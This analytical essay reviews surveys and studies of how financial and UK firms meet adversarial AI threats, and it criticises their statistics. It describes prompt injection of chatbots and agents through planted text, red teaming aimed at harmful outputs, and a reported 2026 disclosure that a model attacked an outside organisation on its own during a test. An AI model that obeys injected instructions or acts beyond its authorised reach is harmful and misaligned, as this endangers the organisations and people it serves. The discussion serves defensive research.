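In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) asked directly about evasion and poisoning. They studied how financial institutions use AI to collect and analyse information about attackers. In February and March 2025 they interviewed six people from banks and consultancies, then received 14 responses to an online questionnaire. Most of the 14 respondents held security jobs, and eight worked in finance.

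Karaosman and colleagues asked their 14 respondents, "Have you already encountered adversarial AI threats (e.g., evasion, data poisoning)?" Five (35.7%) said they had. This is about ten times the 3.6% in the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, who counted only people whose descriptions fitted evasion or poisoning. Karaosman and colleagues do not describe what their five respondents encountered.

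The wording also left room for respondents to count any attack that involved AI. In the interviews, the researchers asked about "adversarial AI threats (e.g., deepfakes, data poisoning, model evasion)", but deepfakes (faked recordings or images of people) are usually meant to deceive people, not models. The questionnaire asked about deepfakes separately, which makes this confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

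Two respondents may also have reported the same incident, because the researchers used the questionnaire to reach additional staff at the organisations where they had held interviews. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

The count of five is uncertain because the abstract gives 28.6%, or four people. The same share had encountered misuse of customer-facing AI systems, such as someone manipulating a chatbot into disclosing sensitive information, so the researchers may have mixed up the two results. The abstract also describes 57.1% of respondents as infrequent users of AI, while the results section has 57.1% using it daily.

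The figure for misuse of customer chatbots is the closest these surveys come to a count of prompt injection in practice. Another 50% of respondents were very concerned about such misuse. The four reports of misuse came without descriptions, however, so they could include customers who tricked a chatbot for fun.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), five of 12 respondents answered yes to "Have you encountered a security issue related to Machine learning during a project?" Descriptions are available for some of these answers. They cover access to private information, general attacks on the system, and devices that could be reverse engineered. One respondent thought that attackers could easily evade the step that turns raw data into features for a model. That would be evasion, but the respondent described a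 weakness, not an attack. A yes answer therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone had attacked the project.

Larger polls by security vendors give high figures for attacks that use AI. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* covers a poll of 500 IT decision-makers by Databarracks, which sells backup and recovery services. Of those polled, 25% had experienced an AI-driven attack, up from 12% in 2025. Darktrace, which sells AI for cybersecurity, surveyed more than 200 security staff in the UK. Greenberg's *Three Quarters of UK Firms Impacted by AI Cyber Threats* reports that 71% said AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisations.

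Neither figure measures attacks on models. Respondents would also struggle to know whether an attack involved AI, because they can't tell from a phishing email whether a person or a language model wrote it. Someone who has read a lot about AI-written phishing may attribute more phishing to AI, so the reported share can rise even if attackers haven't changed their methods.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used a larger and more representative sample for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). It surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, the same share as a year earlier, and 38% had experienced phishing. In follow-up interviews, people said that phishing had become easier for attackers. This could be true even though the total was stable,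 since criminals can use AI to write emails that they would otherwise have written themselves.

On the day the survey was published, Salivio (2026) reported in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* that security specialists doubted whether the government's approach matched the scale of AI-driven threats. They may be right that the survey misses some attacks, because DSIT counts only those that organisations noticed and were willing to report. But people in the security industry benefit when customers worry more.

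### What twelve answers can support

Kakkad and colleagues also tested whether people with a background in security or privacy were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Of the 24 people who responded to their recruitment, 12 qualified and took part. They were working professionals recruited through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023 and through a message board for alumni of the researchers' university. Some answers may therefore be almost three years older than the paper.

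They report that concern correlates with work experience in security and with education in security or privacy, but not with a background in machine learning. This would fit the link between concern and courses on adversarial machine learning in the survey of 139 practitioners. However, they measured "concern" by asking how relevant security is to machine learning, and someone can consider security highly relevant to the field without worrying about an attack on her own system.

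The answers on education in security were as follows.

| Education in security | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No | 3 | 1 | 1 |

One of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without one. If anything, this is evidence against the paper's conclusion that people with a security background are more likely to think about security in machine learning.

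The significance tests are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. If education made no difference, any seven of the 12 people would be equally likely to be the ones with a security education. There are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12, and 28 of them produce exactly this table:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{1}\binom{7}{6}\binom{1}{0}}{\binom{12}{7}} = \frac{28}{792} \approx 0.035.$$

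The paper treats 0.035, the probability of the observed table alone, as the $p$-value. But a $p$-value also has to include every other table that is at least as unlikely, because any single table is improbable when many are possible. Adding those gives 57/792, or 0.07. The same correction changes the other two results much more.

| Background | Value in the paper | Full Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
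| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

The value of 0.001 is also miscalculated, since the paper's formula gives 0.18. None of the three correlations is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 12 people, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

Eight respondents who had worked with neural networks also chose which of several statements about attacks could be true of any neural network. Five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. Poisoning came first, as in two earlier studies, but all these attacks are possible, so choosing one doesn't show that the respondent considers it the most serious.

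Like the samples in the earlier interviews, a sample of this size is better suited to finding out what views practitioners hold than to estimating how common those views are. One respondent recommended that companies hire attackers to try to break their systems, and others wanted companies to filter training data or remove personal details from it. These answers are useful for designing a larger questionnaire.

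The paper also shows how loosely people use the term "generative AI". In its other study, 15 students tried to poison what Kakkad and colleagues call a generative AI chatbot, and none succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed. The chatbot used a support vector machine, an older kind of model, to sort customers' messages into product categories.

### Checks before deployment

The World Economic Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". The share answering yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% of all organisations reported periodic reviews and 24% reported a one-time assessment.

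This is a large increase, though part of it may be due to different people answering in the two years. The figure also measures whether a process exists, not what it includes. A company that buys a chatbot could truthfully answer yes after asking the supplier only where it stores conversations and who can read them. That check could prevent a data leak, but it would not show how the chatbot responds to prompt injection.

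The UK figure is much lower.

| | World Economic Forum | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Executives, academics and others in 92 countries | The person most responsible for cybersecurity at each UK business |
| What "yes" means | A process to assess AI tools before deployment | Practices or processes to manage risks from using AI |
| Share answering yes | 64% | 24% of businesses that use, are adopting or are considering AI |

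The group in the last row made up only 31% of UK businesses, so about 7% of all UK businesses were in it and had such practices. The 24% may understate the share among businesses that actually use AI, because those only considering it have few risks to manage yet. If a third of the group were only considering AI and had no such practices, the share among the rest would be 36%. Company size probably explains much of the remaining difference, since most UK businesses are very small. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the owner or chief executive often answered the survey, and only 3% had someone in an IT job looking after cybersecurity.

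Businesses may also disagree about what counts as AI. techUK's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025 2026* notes that almost half of businesses considered AI not currently relevant to them. Yet 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, and many such products use machine learning to recognise malicious files. A business could therefore answer that AI isn't relevant to it while depending on a model that criminals try to evade.

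For DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses, 50 in each of seven sectors. Stedman, of the research company that ran the survey, says one of the main challenges was establishing how each business used AI.

Many companies also still rely on their suppliers, as Microsoft's interviewers found in 2020. In the DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. Ten of McCormack and colleagues' fifteen interviewees said they had to trust suppliers' compliance without verifying it.

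### Defences for chatbots and agents

According to the finance interviews, banks had tried AI products for analysing threats, but their analysts still relied mainly on fixed rules. Many AI features bundled with other products stayed switched off or in a test environment. The leader of one cyber defence team said his team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against poisoning and manipulation. Concern about attacks on models led this team to use AI less instead of adding a technical defence.

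Staff also used public chatbots for small tasks despite their employers' restrictions. A company would probably count a ban as a mitigation, but a ban protects nothing if employees ignore it. Karaosman and colleagues recommend giving staff an approved way to use a language model that removes confidential details from requests and keeps a log. They also recommend disabling AI features that nobody uses, since an attacker may still be able to reach them.

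Most of the advice about agents comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can accumulate excessive privileges and that attackers can manipulate them through prompt injection. It recommends continuous verification and audit trails. The bank could, for example, let its agent read letters and propose refunds, but require a clerk to approve any payment above €50. This limit would reduce the damage from both attackers' instructions and the agent's own errors, even if the model remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

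Bieringer and colleagues had criticised practitioners for failing to separate attacks on models from ordinary break-ins. Treating the two together makes more sense for AI agents, because the harm depends largely on which systems an agent can reach, but it can still lead to mistakes. For example, a strong password on the agent's account won't stop prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives in a document that the agent is supposed to read.

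### Red teams that look for harmful answers

In 2020, Microsoft's researchers knew of only one company with a red team for AI. By early 2025, Microsoft's own red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends focusing such tests on harms that are likely to occur in the real world. Apruzzese and colleagues had asked academic researchers for something similar.

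Many red teams now spend their time trying to make a model produce harmful text or images. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) held 17 interviews with people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. All had handled harmful content produced by AI, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing didn't qualify because their work concerned faulty cloth, not harm to users. The paper's breakdown of participants adds up to 15, so the total of 17 may include these two.

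Excluding them makes sense in a study of harm to users. But the earlier surveys covered systems like a model that inspects cloth, and a supplier who disguised faulty cloth to pass inspection would be carrying out a physical attack. A company that says it "red-teams its AI" may have tested a chatbot for offensive answers but not tested its other models.

Ren and colleagues found that organisations often made red teaming less effective. Red teamers met resistance from colleagues, and some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after a product was in use. Mink and colleagues had found similar obstacles to defending against evasion, so better knowledge of attacks is unlikely to be enough to improve either red teaming or defences.

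*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on another 22 interviews, some of them with students. The interviewers asked how people create or reuse collections of test prompts, how they categorise harms and how they evaluate results. They chose interviews partly because companies usually keep red teaming confidential. This secrecy also makes it hard to learn which weaknesses red teams find and whether companies fix them.

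### Budgets and the disclosure of July 2026

Ambiguous wording also makes it hard to tell from budget figures whether companies act on their concerns. In PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), 36% of organisations made AI a top priority for their cybersecurity budgets, slightly ahead of cloud security at 34%. This investment in AI does not necessarily go towards protecting it. A company could count the purchase of an AI malware detector, which would give attackers another model to evade. PwC, a consultancy, sells advice on such investments.

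The number of companies selling AI security is growing too. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites studies that counted 66 providers in the UK in 2025 and 111 in 2026. Providers presumably expect customers to spend more, but the number of providers doesn't show how much they have spent. The growth also gives more companies a reason to publish alarming surveys.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked an outside organisation on its own during a test. A company that read about this might have decided to limit what its agents can reach, but it would have had less reason to spend money on defences against poisoning or altered road signs. A survey with questions only about AI security in general would not distinguish between these measures.

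The World Economic Forum, DSIT and PwC surveys were all conducted before the disclosure. CIR Magazine reported the Databarracks poll afterwards, but the respondents may have answered earlier, and the poll's figures cover attacks that use AI. None of these surveys can therefore show whether the disclosure changed companies' priorities or budgets.

DSIT repeats its survey every year but added a section on AI only in the latest edition. In late 2025, 24% of businesses had practices for managing AI risks, a figure that could serve as a baseline for the next edition. If that share rises, DSIT would still need to ask which risks the new practices cover and whether businesses have assigned staff or money to them.
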